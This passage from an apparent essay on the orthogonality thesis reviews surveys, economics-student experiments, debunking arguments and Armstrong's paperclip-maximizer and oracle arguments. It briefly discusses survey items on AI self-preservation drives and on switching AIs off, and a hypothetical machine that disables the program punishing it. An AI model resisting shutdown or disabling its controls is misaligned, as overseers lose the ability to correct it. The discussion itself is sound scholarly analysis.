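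| Question | Accept or lean towards | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Are there objective moral facts? | Moral realism 62%, anti-realism 26% | 1,719 |
| Are moral judgements beliefs? | Cognitivism 69%, non-cognitivism 21% | 1,636 |
| Do moral judgements necessarily motivate? | Internalism 41%, externalism 39% | 1,429 |
| Which view of practical reason? | Aristotelian 39%, Humean 31%, Kantian 19% | 888 |

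The questions in the table are paraphrases. The philosophers saw only labels, such as "Practical reason: Aristotelian, Humean, or Kantian?", and could choose more than one answer. Most of those missing from the percentages were undecided, preferred some other view or found the question unclear.

Humean views about practical reason are therefore common among philosophers, but only a minority (31%) hold them. Nobody has surveyed philosophers on whether they accept the orthogonality thesis. If half of them do, Humeans could make up at most 31 of those 50 percentage points, and the other 19 would have to come from philosophers who don't call themselves Humeans. If only a quarter do, Humean views could in principle account for everyone who accepts it.

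Some philosophers who accept Hume's theory of motivation may also not have chosen the label. Michael Smith defends the theory but thinks that we can rationally criticize what people want for its own sake, so it isn't obvious which answer he should choose. Some philosophers who chose "Aristotelian" may likewise believe that every action requires a desire. The 31 per cent is therefore a rough guide to how many philosophers hold the view that Bostrom says supports his thesis.

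The opposing side doesn't have a majority either. Häggström argued that the convergent-ends view needs moral realism, cognitivism and internalism together, which he called a "tall order". Each is fairly popular, but the share of philosophers who hold all three can't be much more than the 41 per cent who are internalists. It could be far lower, since the published percentages don't show how many internalists are also realists.

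About a fifth of the philosophers who saw the question on practical reason skipped it or said they didn't know the issue well enough. Bourget and Chalmers required only a random sixth of respondents to answer it, so most of those who answered had volunteered for extra questions. When they analysed only that sixth and corrected for gender and specialism, the three views stayed in the same order. They could not correct for other differences between the philosophers who took part and the 77 per cent who didn't.

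### Specialism and place of training

Bourget and Chalmers also looked for characteristics that correlate with particular views. A correlation is 0 if two things are unrelated and 1 or −1 if they go together perfectly, in the same or opposite directions.

Philosophers who specialize in decision theory were more likely to be Humeans about practical reason, with a correlation of 0.21. This is the closest the survey comes to evidence for the counter-debunker, because decision theorists regularly work with utility functions. Specialists in ancient philosophy were less likely to be Humeans, with a correlation of −0.22, and tended to be Aristotelians instead.

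These relationships are weak. A correlation of 0.21 means that only about 4 per cent of the variation in one thing is associated with variation in the other (0.21 squared is about 0.04). Only 48 of the 1,785 respondents listed decision theory as a specialism, so even if specialising in it made all of them Humeans, it could not explain much about philosophers in general.

It is also unclear whether the training or the belief came first. Among philosophers with a definite view, 78 per cent of specialists in the philosophy of religion believed in God, compared with 17 per cent of other philosophers. Presumably this is mainly because religious people are much more likely to take up the subject. Similarly, someone who already thinks of goals as given may enjoy decision theory more than someone who doesn't. Bourget and Chalmers say that their data do not reveal the direction of influence.

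Where philosophers trained bears more directly on Cohen's worry about Oxford and Harvard. Philosophers with a doctorate from Oceania (mostly Australia) were somewhat more likely to be Humeans, with a correlation of 0.16. The published list of strong correlations includes no similar result for philosophers who were born in Oceania or work there. This is only weak evidence that training has an effect. The list includes just the clearest results from a very large number of comparisons, and students often choose a department because they already like how its members think.

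The survey suggests that philosophers seldom change their minds once they have jobs. Bourget and Chalmers had asked 30 of the same questions in 2009. In comparable departments, support for internalism about moral motivation fell from 34.9 to 29.6 per cent between 2009 and 2020, while support for externalism rose from 29.8 to 33.2 per cent. Among the people who answered both times, the two views were tied in both years. The swing therefore seems to have come mainly from differences between the people in the two samples, such as younger philosophers replacing older ones. If training matters, it probably has most of its effect before people become professors and are surveyed.

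### Surveys of AI researchers

Many people who discuss the orthogonality thesis work on AI and have never studied Hume. In February and March 2022 Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers about the risks of advanced systems and presented arguments for the danger. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, Gates selected 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers to two leading machine-learning conferences, which avoids hearing only from enthusiasts who volunteer. Five or six months later, 51 per cent said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. There was no comparison group, and people may say this to be polite, but the result suggests that an hour or so of argument can affect what some researchers believe.

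Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) and showed some of them a summary of Stuart Russell's argument that a capable machine could pursue a badly specified objective. Of those who answered, 41 per cent called this a "very important problem" and 13 per cent placed it among the most important in the field. The summary described the machine's objective in economists' terms, as a utility function that a human designer specifies. The answers show that many researchers take the problem seriously when it is described this way, but not whether the economists' terms made it more convincing.

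Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, came closer to the subject of goals. Field used a language model to extract the main objections from 42 of Gates's interviews, and turned the nine most common into statements. He then emailed a survey to 1,090 people, mostly authors of conference papers, and 111 responded. These three statements are the most relevant:

| Statement | Agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
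|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives" | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| "Self-preservation and control drives will spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs" | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

The last three columns are averages on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh, so they are probably based on seven people, most of them from the fellowship programme in which Field did the research.

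None of the nine statements is the orthogonality thesis. The thesis is about which goals an intelligent agent could have, not whether companies will build agents, so a person could accept it and still expect future AIs to be tools without goals. The statement about self-preservation concerns instrumental convergence. One respondent wrote that "Intelligence and Autonomy are orthogonal", but added that language models have no objectives of their own. That claim is about whether an intelligent system must have goals. A survey could easily count people as supporters of the thesis because they use the word "orthogonal".

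Respondents who knew the AI safety literature were less likely to expect AIs to be tools without goals. The figure was 29 per cent among those who knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, compared with 41 per cent among everyone else. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the research. The figures are also consistent with people absorbing a picture of AI as an agent from reading this literature, and they don't show which explanation is right. Only about 21 per cent of the sample, or 23 people, knew the term that well, so the difference would disappear if about three of them had answered differently.

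Other results count against the idea that people need to know the literature to expect machines to have drives. Of the respondents, 51 per cent agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge, and 63 per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, so at least 14 per cent must belong to both groups.

The people most worried about AI were also slightly less familiar than others with the four technical terms from machine learning that Field asked about. One might have expected the reverse if years of training models made people see goals as interchangeable parts. But this is weak evidence about the counter-debunkers' claim, because none of the four terms came from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning they usually blame.

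Field also ran a small experiment, the closest existing precedent for a test of the frames. He randomly assigned each participant one of four texts. Three warned about powerful technology: an excerpt by Russell, Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, and part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention human extinction. Participants rated the nine statements before and after reading. Their concern rose a little, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the three warnings did not clearly raise it more than the magazine article did. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

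### How economics students behave

Experiments on economics students are older and larger. They mostly measure whether people share money or cooperate.

Gerald Marwell and Ruth Ames started the debate with *Economists Free Ride, Does Anyone Else?* (1981). They gave participants tokens to divide between a private account, which paid only the investor, and a group account, which paid more in total but split the proceeds among everyone. Each person earned the most by keeping all their tokens in the private account while others contributed to the group. Most groups put between 40 and 60 per cent of their tokens into the group account, but first-year graduate students in economics put in about 20 per cent.

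This comparison can't show that studying economics made the graduate students selfish. They were older than many of the other participants, some of whom were still at high school, and they had chosen to study economics. They may also have recognized the game, since economists had written a good deal about people who enjoy public goods without paying for them.

For *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* (1993), Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan had Cornell University students play the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Economics majors defected about 60 per cent of the time, and other students about 39 per cent. Students of other subjects cooperated more if they were further into their degrees, but this difference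 was barely present among economics majors. Studying economics may hold back a change that other students go through, but the researchers compared different people in different years instead of following the same people over time.

In *Are Political Economists Selfish and Indoctrinated?* (2003), Bruno Frey and Stephan Meier tested whether studying economics makes students less generous. They used records from the University of Zurich, where students decided each semester whether to give 7 francs to a fund for students in financial need and 5 francs to one for foreign students. Economics students gave less often than others, but the gap existed before their first lecture and did not widen as they studied. Frey and Meier concluded that the gap arises because less generous people choose economics, not because of the training.

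The Zurich records show what people did with their own money when they had no reason to think an experimenter was watching. But small donations are only one kind of behavior, and a lesson about self-interest might change how someone plays a game without changing their charitable giving.

John Ifcher and Homa Zarghamee therefore assigned lessons at random in *The Rapid Evolution of Homo Economicus* (2018). Participants played four games before and after a brief lesson, which for some included economists' usual assumptions about self-interest and strategy. Those participants chose more selfishly after the lesson in three of the games. For example, they kept more when dividing money with a stranger who had no say. People who had studied economics before were more selfish at the start, but the lesson had about the same effect on them as on everyone else.

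The researchers assigned the lessons at random, so self-selection can't explain this result. Participants may have taken the lesson as a hint about how to play, though, and its effect was measured within a single session. The experiment shows that an economic frame can influence people for at least a few minutes, but it didn't test whether that influence lasts for years.

### What they expect of others

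Academic training can change what students expect of other people without changing how selfishly they act themselves. A generous student might learn in a lecture that most people are selfish, then lock up her bicycle more carefully but keep giving to charity. Expectations matter more for the orthogonality thesis because it is about what other minds could be like.

Frank and his colleagues asked students at the start and end of a semester how likely they would be to return a lost envelope containing $100, and how likely a stranger would be to return theirs. One group was taking introductory economics with a specialist in game theory, another with a specialist in economic development, and a third was taking astronomy. The game theorist's students became the most cynical about both themselves and other people. The difference between the two economics classes suggests that what a teacher emphasizes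 may matter as much as the subject of the course. But each class had only one teacher, so the difference could also have come from something else about the teachers.

Later work has been less alarming. Daniele Girardi and colleagues, in *Does Studying Economics Make You Selfish?* (2024), followed students through four versions of an intermediate microeconomics course and compared how much they changed with how much students not taking one changed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that economics students give away $4 on average in September and $3 in December, while the others go from $5 to $4. Economics students are less generous at both dates, but both groups' giving has fallen by a dollar, so the course has had no effect. The researchers found no clear effect of any of the courses on how selfish students were or how selfish they expected others to be.

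These students had already taken some economics, so an introductory course might have changed them earlier. The study is still better evidence than a laboratory session about what a real semester of teaching does. Together, the experiments suggest that people who choose economics differ from others before they study it, that a pointed lesson can influence them briefly, and that an ordinary course has at most a small lasting effect on how selfish they are or expect others to be.

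### From selfishness to orthogonality

None of these researchers asked about intelligence and final goals. They studied *homo economicus* as a selfish person, not as a utility maximizer, which is the sense that resembles the orthogonality thesis. An economics course could therefore make students more cynical without making them more likely to accept the thesis.

A course could also teach that goals are arbitrary without making anyone cynical. A lecturer might always use charities as her examples, showing how a famine-relief agency, a museum and a donkey sanctuary would each maximize a different utility function. Her students might finish the course convinced that an intelligent agent can have any goal, but as generous as they began, so every experiment described above would have recorded no effect.

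So neither the null results from Zurich and from Girardi and colleagues nor the positive results settle whether training in economics shapes belief in orthogonality. The null results are relevant mainly as a caution against overestimating what a course can do. But people have strong opinions about whether strangers are honest, based on a lifetime of dealing with them, and these may resist a semester of lectures. No one has comparable experience with superintelligent machines, so the way a course frames the subject might have much more influence on what people believe about them.

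### An experiment that would test it

The missing study would not be difficult to design. The researchers would recruit adults who had never taken a course in economics, philosophy or machine learning, and randomly assign each to one of three introductory lessons of the same length:

- **Economic.** Agents have utility functions, and rational choice means getting as much utility as possible from the options available.
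- **Kantian.** Reason can judge ends as well as means, as when we recognize that someone else's pain gives us a reason to act.
- **Neutral.** This could be a history of computer hardware, which says nothing about goals.

None of the lessons would mention superintelligence. Participants would state their beliefs before the lesson, just after it and six months later. Preferably, they would do so in what looked like an unrelated survey, so that they would be less likely to give the answer they thought the teacher wanted.

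The questions would have to distinguish the two versions of the thesis. For the possibility version, participants could rate from 0 to 100 how likely it is that a machine far more intelligent than any human could care only about making paperclips. For the tendency version, they could say whether more intelligent AI systems are more likely to have good goals. An economics lesson might easily raise agreement with the first version without changing agreement with the second.

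Such a study would need many more people than Field had. As a rule of thumb, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between two groups, each group needs about

16 × (spread of the answers / size of the difference)²

people, where the spread is the standard deviation. If answers on the 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 30 and the lessons make a difference of 5 points, each group needs 16 × 36, or 576 people. If a third of them can't be found after six months, the researchers should start with about 860 in each. With 22 people per group, they could reliably detect only a difference of about 26 points.

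If the economic lesson did raise belief in the thesis, and the effect lasted, this would support the claim that the frame causes the belief, but the lesson might have worked by giving people a good reason. The researchers could test for this by adding questions with known answers. One might be whether a chess program could be unbeatable at chess and unable to play draughts, which is possible. Another might be whether a machine could announce in advance what each person will do and always be right, even about someone who hears every announcement and is able and determined to do the opposite. That is impossible, though easy to imagine if one doesn't think about it for long.

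If the economic lesson made people more willing to accept the possible combinations but not the impossible ones, it would have improved their judgement, and their new confidence in the thesis would deserve some weight. If it increased their willingness to accept both kinds by the same amount, they would be accepting combinations regardless of whether those combinations were possible, which is what the counter-debunker needs to show.

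A brief lesson is still a poor substitute for a doctorate. To study longer training, researchers could ask new students of economics, philosophy, computer science and biology the same questions and repeat them each year until graduation, as Girardi and colleagues did over a single course. Where a university fills a popular course by lottery, researchers could compare the students who won a place with those who lost, since any initial differences between the two groups would be due to chance.

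## What remains when both sides are debunked

Suppose somebody ran that experiment and found that an economics lesson makes people accept possible and impossible combinations alike. Belief in the orthogonality thesis would lose some of its support. But the opposite belief might lose support too, if Bostrom is right that people hold it because they picture every mind as a human one. Even then, the two beliefs usually wouldn't be equally likely to be true.

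### Lewis and Bulverism

C. S. Lewis objected to this way of arguing. In an essay from the 1940s, which Futility Closet (2023) quotes, he complained that people had come to assume their opponents were wrong, without showing it, and went straight to explaining how they "became so silly". He called this vice "Bulverism" after an imaginary inventor, Ezekiel Bulver. As a small boy, Bulver heard his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother reply that his father only said so because he was a man.

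Lewis compared a system of thought to a sum. If we suspect that someone's answer is wishful thinking, we can check only by working through the sum ourselves. If the answer is wrong, we can then ask what led the person astray. In another passage, quoted in a reader's comment on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017), Lewis says that all beliefs have causes and that a reason is a special kind of cause. The Bulverist tries to show that "the other man has causes and not reasons" and that the reverse is true of himself.

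Bostrom gets the order wrong by Lewis's standard, because he explains why people hold the opposite belief before he argues for his own, but he does argue for it. Someone who dismisses Bostrom for thinking like an economist, without answering his argument, is much closer to Bulver's mother, who dismissed her husband's argument because he was a man.

Lewis's rule works well when there is an argument to check. But if someone feels sure that a brilliant machine would be kind and can't say why, we have only their belief to go on. To decide how much that belief counts as evidence, we have to ask what makes people believe such things.

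### Applying a theory to its author

The sociologist Karl Mannheim thought that people should explain their own beliefs the same way they explain their opponents'. In *Ideology and Utopia* (1929) he distinguished two kinds of suspicion. The first is that an opponent makes a particular claim because it serves his interests. For example, a critic might say that Craig Kaplan is optimistic about superintelligence because he wants to promote his plan for it. The second is that an opponent's whole way of thinking, including his concepts, grew out of the life of his group. A critic might say, for instance, that economists can't help seeing a mind as a utility function.

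In passages collected in *Karl Mannheim*, a page of quotations, Mannheim says that people who explain their opponents' ideas by social position, but treat their own as absolute, have not yet taken "the decisive step forward". That step requires the courage to analyse every point of view, including their own. He thought that knowledge which grows out of a particular way of life is still knowledge, though not absolute, and called this position "relationism" to distinguish it from relativism.

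Critics soon asked whether Mannheim had taken the step himself. Max Horkheimer pointed out in *A New Concept of Ideology?* (1930) that Mannheim believed the study of history gradually reveals the essence of humanity. By Mannheim's own theory, this belief should also be a product of a particular social position. The Marxist philosopher Georg Lukács, quoted in *Ideology, Epistemology and Work*, made a similar complaint. Mannheim had given a special role to intellectuals who are relatively unattached to any social class, and Lukács asked why their thinking, unlike everyone else's, was not bound to their situation.

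The sociologist David Bloor made this requirement explicit in his plan for studying scientific knowledge. *Strong Programme*, a set of course slides, quotes four principles from his 1976 book. One is that the sociologist's explanations must also apply to sociology. Another is that the "same types of cause" should explain true beliefs and false ones. So if a historian cites chemists' training to explain why they believed in phlogiston, a substance that doesn't exist, she should also look at training to explain why they believed in oxygen.

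Bloor's symmetry principle doesn't imply that true and false beliefs are equally well supported. In a blog post, Nerlich (2021) quotes a reader's comment that such symmetry is "different to 'debunking'". Suppose one thermometer works and another is stuck at 20 degrees. On a 20-degree day they agree, and physical causes explain both readings, but only the working thermometer would have read differently on a colder day. Similarly, upbringing and education might explain both belief in the orthogonality thesis and belief in convergent ends, even if only one group had been taught to respond to the relevant facts.

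### Trusting oneself

Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, examines how people use claims of bias to avoid changing their minds. One example is a long political disagreement between the philosophers Hilary Putnam and Robert Nozick. Putnam decided that Nozick's emotions and judgements prevented him from having a certain kind of sensitivity about politics, and Putnam did not change his own views.

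Some people infer bias from the disagreement itself, reasoning that they are right and their opponent is well informed, so the opponent must be biased. This reasoning would let anyone dismiss anyone, including people who know far more. Others claim to have more self-knowledge than their opponents. The philosopher Richard Fumerton admitted to thinking this about many other academics, and to sounding "like a bit of a jerk".

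Ballantyne replies that psychologists have found a "bias blind spot", a widespread tendency to see bias in others more than in oneself. We judge other people by what they do, but we look for our own biases by introspection, which misses most of them. He compares this to the situation of a pilot at high altitude, where lack of oxygen impairs people's reasoning without their noticing. The physiologist J. S. Haldane, who tested thin air on himself in a steel chamber, realized only afterwards that he couldn't have been sane at the time. The pilot needs an oxygen detector because she can't rule out impairment by checking that her fuel calculations seem right.

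A more respectable approach is to name a specific cause of bias. At a school music contest, the man next to you says Aksel played better than Kirsten, and you discover he is Aksel's father. You can reasonably discount his opinion. But suppose he also judges such contests professionally and has been trained to avoid favouritism. Ballantyne calls this an "enlightening" factor, and says people seldom look for such factors in those who disagree with them. He also warns that if the cause of bias applies to us too, the argument will "explode in our hands".

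The anthropomorphism explanation carries this risk because Bostrom has spent his life among humans too. He needs a reason to think that he has escaped the habit he finds in others. He could say that people who have studied abstract agents have practised imagining minds with no human desires. The training that the counter-debunker calls a source of bias would then improve their judgment. Neither Bostrom nor his critics can settle this by noticing how clear their own thinking feels. Questions with known answers about which machines are possible could provide an independent check.

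### A two-sided example

The two explanations might discredit both beliefs, only one of them, or neither. To compare these outcomes, suppose for simplicity that either the orthogonality thesis or the convergent-ends view is true, and that you initially consider them equally likely.

An expert tells you that she believes the orthogonality thesis. Experts like her believe it with probability 0.6 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false, so her testimony multiplies the odds in its favour by 3:1. You also have an intuition that very intelligent minds end up with good goals. People like you have this intuition with probability 0.3 if the thesis is true and 0.6 if it is false, so it multiplies the odds by 1:2. If the testimony and the intuition are independent, then together they give

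1/1 × 3/1 × 1/2 = 3/2

or a probability of 60 per cent that the thesis is true.

If neither explanation succeeds, you stay at 60 per cent. If both succeed completely, the expert's training would have convinced her, and growing up among humans would have given you the intuition, whether or not the claim is true. Both multipliers then become 1:1, and you return to even odds. If only the explanation of her testimony succeeds, your intuition leaves you at 1:2, or 33 per cent. If only the explanation of your intuition succeeds, her testimony leaves you at 3:1, or 75 per cent.

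A debunking explanation can also succeed in part. Suppose half the experts would believe the thesis with probability 0.6 even if it were false. Averaged over all the experts, the probability of believing the thesis if it is false rises from 0.2 to 0.4, so an expert's testimony favours the thesis by only 3:2. If you still trust your intuition fully, the odds on the thesis become 3:4, a probability of 43 per cent. You now think the thesis is probably false, although you have only learned that half its experts are less reliable than you thought.

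If you halve your trust in the intuition instead, its multiplier becomes 0.45/0.6, or 3:4. With the testimony at full strength, the odds are 9:4, a probability of 69 per cent.

The same calculations give very different results for people with other starting odds:

| Starting odds for the thesis | Both trusted | Both fully debunked | Only testimony half trusted | Only intuition half trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
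| 4:1 | 86% | 80% | 75% | 90% |
| 1:1 | 60% | 50% | 43% | 69% |
| 1:4 | 27% | 20% | 16% | 36% |

Someone who started at 4:1 in favor of the thesis therefore still thinks it is probably true after both beliefs have lost all their support, and only someone who started at even odds ends up at even odds.

The starting odds are hard to set, partly because they depend on how the possibilities are divided. Someone who counts two views might start at even odds. But intelligent minds might also come to share bad goals, as in the competition between machines that Miller and colleagues described. Someone who gave equal weight to shared good goals, shared bad goals and no shared goals would start with the thesis at 1:2. Another person might favour the possibility version from the start, because it would be false only if some very general law ruled out nearly every other combination of goals and intelligence.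 Training may also affect the starting odds, so an economist who says the thesis seemed likely before she heard any evidence may just be repeating what she was taught.

### Whether the two explanations are equally strong

The anthropomorphism explanation has an advantage because we know that anthropomorphism misleads people. For example, people attribute wants to cars, and we can check that cars have none. Nobody has a comparable record of economics or reinforcement learning misleading people about possible minds.

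Anthropomorphism better explains why people expect machines to be like us than why they expect machines to be good. Clever people can be selfish or cruel, so someone who models a superintelligence on human beings could just as easily expect a tyrant. Even the alien on the pulp magazine covers Bostrom discusses is a monster. Something else must explain why people expect a superintelligence to be kind, perhaps wishful thinking or a habit of associating intelligence with the teachers and scientists they admire.

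The explanation from economics fits the content of the belief more closely, because economics students practise giving agents any goal. But relatively few people have had this training, and Wiener drew a similar fear from old stories about wishes. Nobody has shown that the training causes the belief.

The two beliefs might also differ in what else supports them. Someone who simply feels that superintelligence would be benevolent has almost no other support for that belief once he discounts the feeling, so he should return to the probability he would assign without it. Someone who learned the orthogonality thesis in an economics course can still read Bostrom's and Armstrong's arguments and see whether they convince her. Defenders of the thesis therefore have an advantage over people who have only an intuition.

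It gives them no such advantage over people who have published arguments for convergent ends. *Against Coercion* contains one such argument, and defenders of the view can also draw on Nagel and Korsgaard. Plenty of people believe in orthogonality because they once heard about a paperclip maximizer and found the idea vivid, which puts them in the same position as the man with the intuition. Yet defenders of orthogonality sometimes compare their own best writers with their opponents' most casual supporters. Careful believers on both sides have arguments, and we can't learn how good those arguments are by studying the people who make them.

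### Debunking the counter-debunker

People who use this method against the orthogonality thesis were also influenced by what they were taught. A philosopher who learned from Kant or Aristotle that reason can judge ends may find a brilliant paperclip maximizer almost a contradiction in terms. A Christian may have learned as a child that the greatest possible mind is also perfectly good.

Lewis gives a sophisticated version of this religious outlook in *God in the Dock*. He argues that people don't want evil for its own sake, and that cruelty comes from things like resentment, ambition and greed. In his view, good can "see all round evil", but not vice versa. A reader raised with this idea might easily assume that terrible goals come from a failure of understanding. But the same religion includes Satan, who is traditionally very clever and has very bad intentions, so a religious upbringing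 could make either view seem natural.

A defender of orthogonality can therefore say that the counter-debunker doubts the thesis only because she is a Kantian. The counter-debunker can then ask where the defender's suspicion of Kantians came from, and so on. *Pursuing consistency in relativist sociology of scientific knowledge* (1998) describes a similar regress for relativists, who must treat each of their own statements as relative too. In *The bias paradox*, Mugg and Khalidi raise a related worry about human rationality in general, that we would have to use our reasoning to find out whether it is any good.

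The regress is less troubling than it looks, because a new accusation matters only if the previous one rested on somebody's word. Suppose a witness says he saw the defendant at the scene, and this moves a juror from even odds of guilt to 3:1. A second witness says the first took a bribe. The juror believes her and returns to even odds, but then learns that she has a grudge against the first witness and would have accused him whether or not he took a bribe. If the juror has no other reason to suspect a bribe, the odds should return to 3:1. But if the second witness had produced a bank statement showing the payment, her grudge would make no difference, because the juror could read the statement himself.

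The same is true of the counter-debunker. If she offers only her impression that economists have a narrow view of minds, we can fairly ask whether her Kantian education gave her that impression. But if she has run a good randomized experiment, her education doesn't matter, because a committed Humean could repeat the experiment. The regress stops when someone produces evidence that opponents can check without trusting the person who found it. Vavova's rule also stops it when nobody has any evidence, since the mere fact that a critic could have been educated differently is no sign that she is mistaken.

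### Whether suspending judgement settles how to act

A person who finds both explanations convincing, and can't decide between the remaining arguments, may want to suspend judgement. Ballantyne ends by wondering whether thinkers could aim only to consider how things are, without reaching conclusions, and whether this would help them notice their own biases. *Karl Mannheim* concedes that people may need some "intellectual self-assurance" to act. Someone deciding whether to build or allow a very powerful AI can't wait for that assurance, because carrying on as before is also a decision.

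She can still act sensibly without it. Suppose, unrealistically, that a machine will certainly do harm if the orthogonality thesis is true and certainly be benevolent if it is false. Call the harm 100, and suppose a precaution would prevent it but has drawbacks, measured on the same scale. The precaution is worth taking if its drawbacks are less than 100 multiplied by the probability that the thesis is true. For the person who started with even odds, debunking both beliefs lowered this probability from 60 to 50 per cent, which changes what she should do only if the drawbacks are between 50 and 60. Everyone in the table should take a precaution with drawbacks of 5, including the person who thinks the thesis is only 16 per cent likely, and none of them should take one with drawbacks of 95.

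The consequences therefore matter as much as the odds, and people disagree about both. If a benevolent machine could cure most diseases, delaying it by ten years as a precaution might lead to millions of preventable deaths.

A decision about a particular machine also depends on much more than whether the orthogonality thesis is true. Someone certain that every superintelligence would be kind might still want precautions, because a machine might be clever enough to do great damage well before it was intelligent enough to become good.

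## Direct arguments for and against convergent ends

Someone who distrusts what her training taught her about goals can still believe the orthogonality thesis if she finds a good argument for it that doesn't depend on that training. Several well-known arguments for and against the thesis don't rely on economics, reinforcement learning or Hume. A few others implicitly rely on one of them.

### The AIXI designer

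In *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong argues that highly intelligent agents could have more or less any final goal, a restricted form of the possibility version. Like Bostrom, he makes exceptions for goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and for goals too complex to use.

He begins with AIXI, an impossible machine that always chooses the action with the highest expected reward. We can attach a reward to any goal we can measure, so there is a version of AIXI for each such goal. We can still imagine asking AIXI to design a smaller AI that could exist in our universe and would serve the same goal. If AIXI would succeed, the smaller AI is possible.

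This argument depends on the reinforcement-learning framework. Hutter defined AIXI to pursue any reward, so someone who doubts that a brilliant mind could want paperclips won't accept AIXI as an example of such a mind. The argument also assumes that an efficient paperclip maker could exist in our universe, since otherwise AIXI couldn't design one. Armstrong gives an alternative without rewards, in which a supercomputer outside the universe predicts events and advises an obedient agent inside it. But this still assumes that the supercomputer has no preference about how the agent uses its advice.

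### What a denier must accept

Armstrong then lists what people have to believe if they deny the thesis. There must be some goal, G, for which all of these are true:

- No efficient agent with goal G can exist in the real world.
- A being with unlimited intelligence, time and resources that wanted G would fail to design such an agent.
- A highly motivated human society would also fail, even with a million years and huge resources.
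- A rich and highly motivated human society could not achieve G by its own efforts.
- No alien society could do so either.
- No pattern of reinforcement learning could train an efficient agent to pursue G.
- No evolutionary pressure could produce one.

He calls these "extraordinarily strong claims", but he also says that the later ones follow from the first, so they are not seven separate reasons to accept the thesis. Someone with a good reason to accept the first claim can accept the others as consequences. For example, because nobody can square the circle with a ruler and compass, a million-year project or an alien project to do it would fail.

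The claim about human societies is easier to test against experience, and Armstrong thinks it contradicts everything we know about human nature. Societies have organized genocides very competently. If a powerful being threatened to destroy us unless we made as many paperclips as possible, we would probably become good at making them, but we would be doing it to survive. A believer in convergent ends can agree that intelligent people will work towards almost anything under threat, and still deny that a very intelligent being could want paperclips for their own sake.

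### The range of human motives

Armstrong next argues from the variety of human goals. He assumes that if we could build an AI as intelligent as a human, we could give it any goal that some human has had. If the AI were a digital copy of a person's brain, it would automatically have that person's goals. To show how enormously human goals vary, Armstrong mentions saints, serial killers, firefighters, self-cannibals and the many people who used to enjoy watching executions. Among scientists, he contrasts the humanitarian Charles Darwin with the vindictive Isaac Newton and with Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological weapons programme in the Second World War.

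This argument uses none of the three frames, since the facts about Newton and Ishii don't depend on economics. It is good evidence that human-level intelligence doesn't force people to be good. It is weaker evidence about minds far above the human level, whose values might vary less. It doesn't support the tendency version either, because hand-picked examples can't show whether clever people are kinder on average.

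To get from human goals to paperclips, Armstrong suggests starting with a charity worker who is obsessed with saving lives but has no wish to meet the people she saves. We might operate on her mind, or a digital copy of it, to replace "saving lives" with "maximising the number of paperclips". He admits this is more speculative. It assumes that we could swap one goal for another without damaging her abilities, as if she had the separate utility function that Armstrong elsewhere says humans lack.

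### Joining algorithms together

People will do many things only as a means to something else, such as filling in forms, walking other people's dogs or bombing villages. Armstrong points out that a man with a gun to his head may work hard at whatever the gunman wants without becoming any less intelligent.

He proposes putting the gunman and the threatened man into one machine. The gunman can be a very simple program that counts paperclips and punishes or erases the other part if there are too few. The rest of the machine has to be intelligent and want to survive. Wherever we put the whole machine, it makes paperclips, so it passes Armstrong's informal test for having a goal.

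A critic can object that the clever part still wants only to survive, and that the part that cares about paperclips isn't clever. The clever part also has good reason to disable the gunman. Armstrong replies that a human-like agent might come to share the gunman's goals, as hostages sometimes sympathize with their captors. The machine would then contain an intelligent agent that wanted paperclips, but whether a superintelligence would react like a hostage is part of the dispute.

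His argument about oracles is stronger. An oracle is a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world. A human-level AI whose goal is to make paperclips could ask an oracle how many paperclips each of its possible plans would produce, and then carry out the best one. Together they would act as a superintelligent paperclip maximizer. So if such a maximizer is impossible, either oracles are impossible or something prevents anyone from using them this way. Armstrong finds this hard to believe, because any superintelligence has to be able to predict the consequences of its actions, and it would be strange for it to lose this ability if its goals changed.

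The oracle argument assumes that a system could predict the world extremely well without acquiring aims that would make it refuse to help. It doesn't require a utility function, a reward, or Hume's theory of motivation. A critic might reject this assumption by arguing that answering difficult questions requires deciding what to investigate, which makes the oracle an agent that might come to care about what people do with its answers.

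Armstrong also considers how a villain could exploit a machine that was good. The machine might agree to make paperclips for one day in return for some large benefit to humanity. The villain switches it off that evening without providing the benefit, then starts a fresh copy the next morning with the same offer. This trick fails if the machine sees through it, as a superintelligence very well might.

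### "Rational beings" and "efficient algorithms"

Armstrong notes that people find convergence plausible when it is described as all rational beings following the same morality, but ridiculous when it is described as all "superefficient algorithms" accomplishing the same task. He quotes an online commenter who asked how good a chess computer would have to become before it started feeding the hungry.

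He uses the contrast to argue against the convergent-ends view, but it also supports the counter-debunker. If replacing "rational being" with "algorithm" can make a claim sound ridiculous, people who talk about algorithms all day at work may find the orthogonality thesis obvious for the same reason. The chess computer is a fair example of skill without kindness, but like DeepMind's Go programs, it contains no information about people.

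Armstrong argues more convincingly in the same part of the paper that convergence would have to happen despite some designers' efforts to prevent it. A designer with terrible goals who suspected that intelligent machines become kind would try to stop this, for instance by building a machine that ignored morality. Armstrong also asks why, if machines don't keep the goals their designers intended, their goals would converge rather than diverge. A believer in convergent ends can answer that truth would make them converge, as it does when people with different starting assumptions reach the same answer in mathematics.

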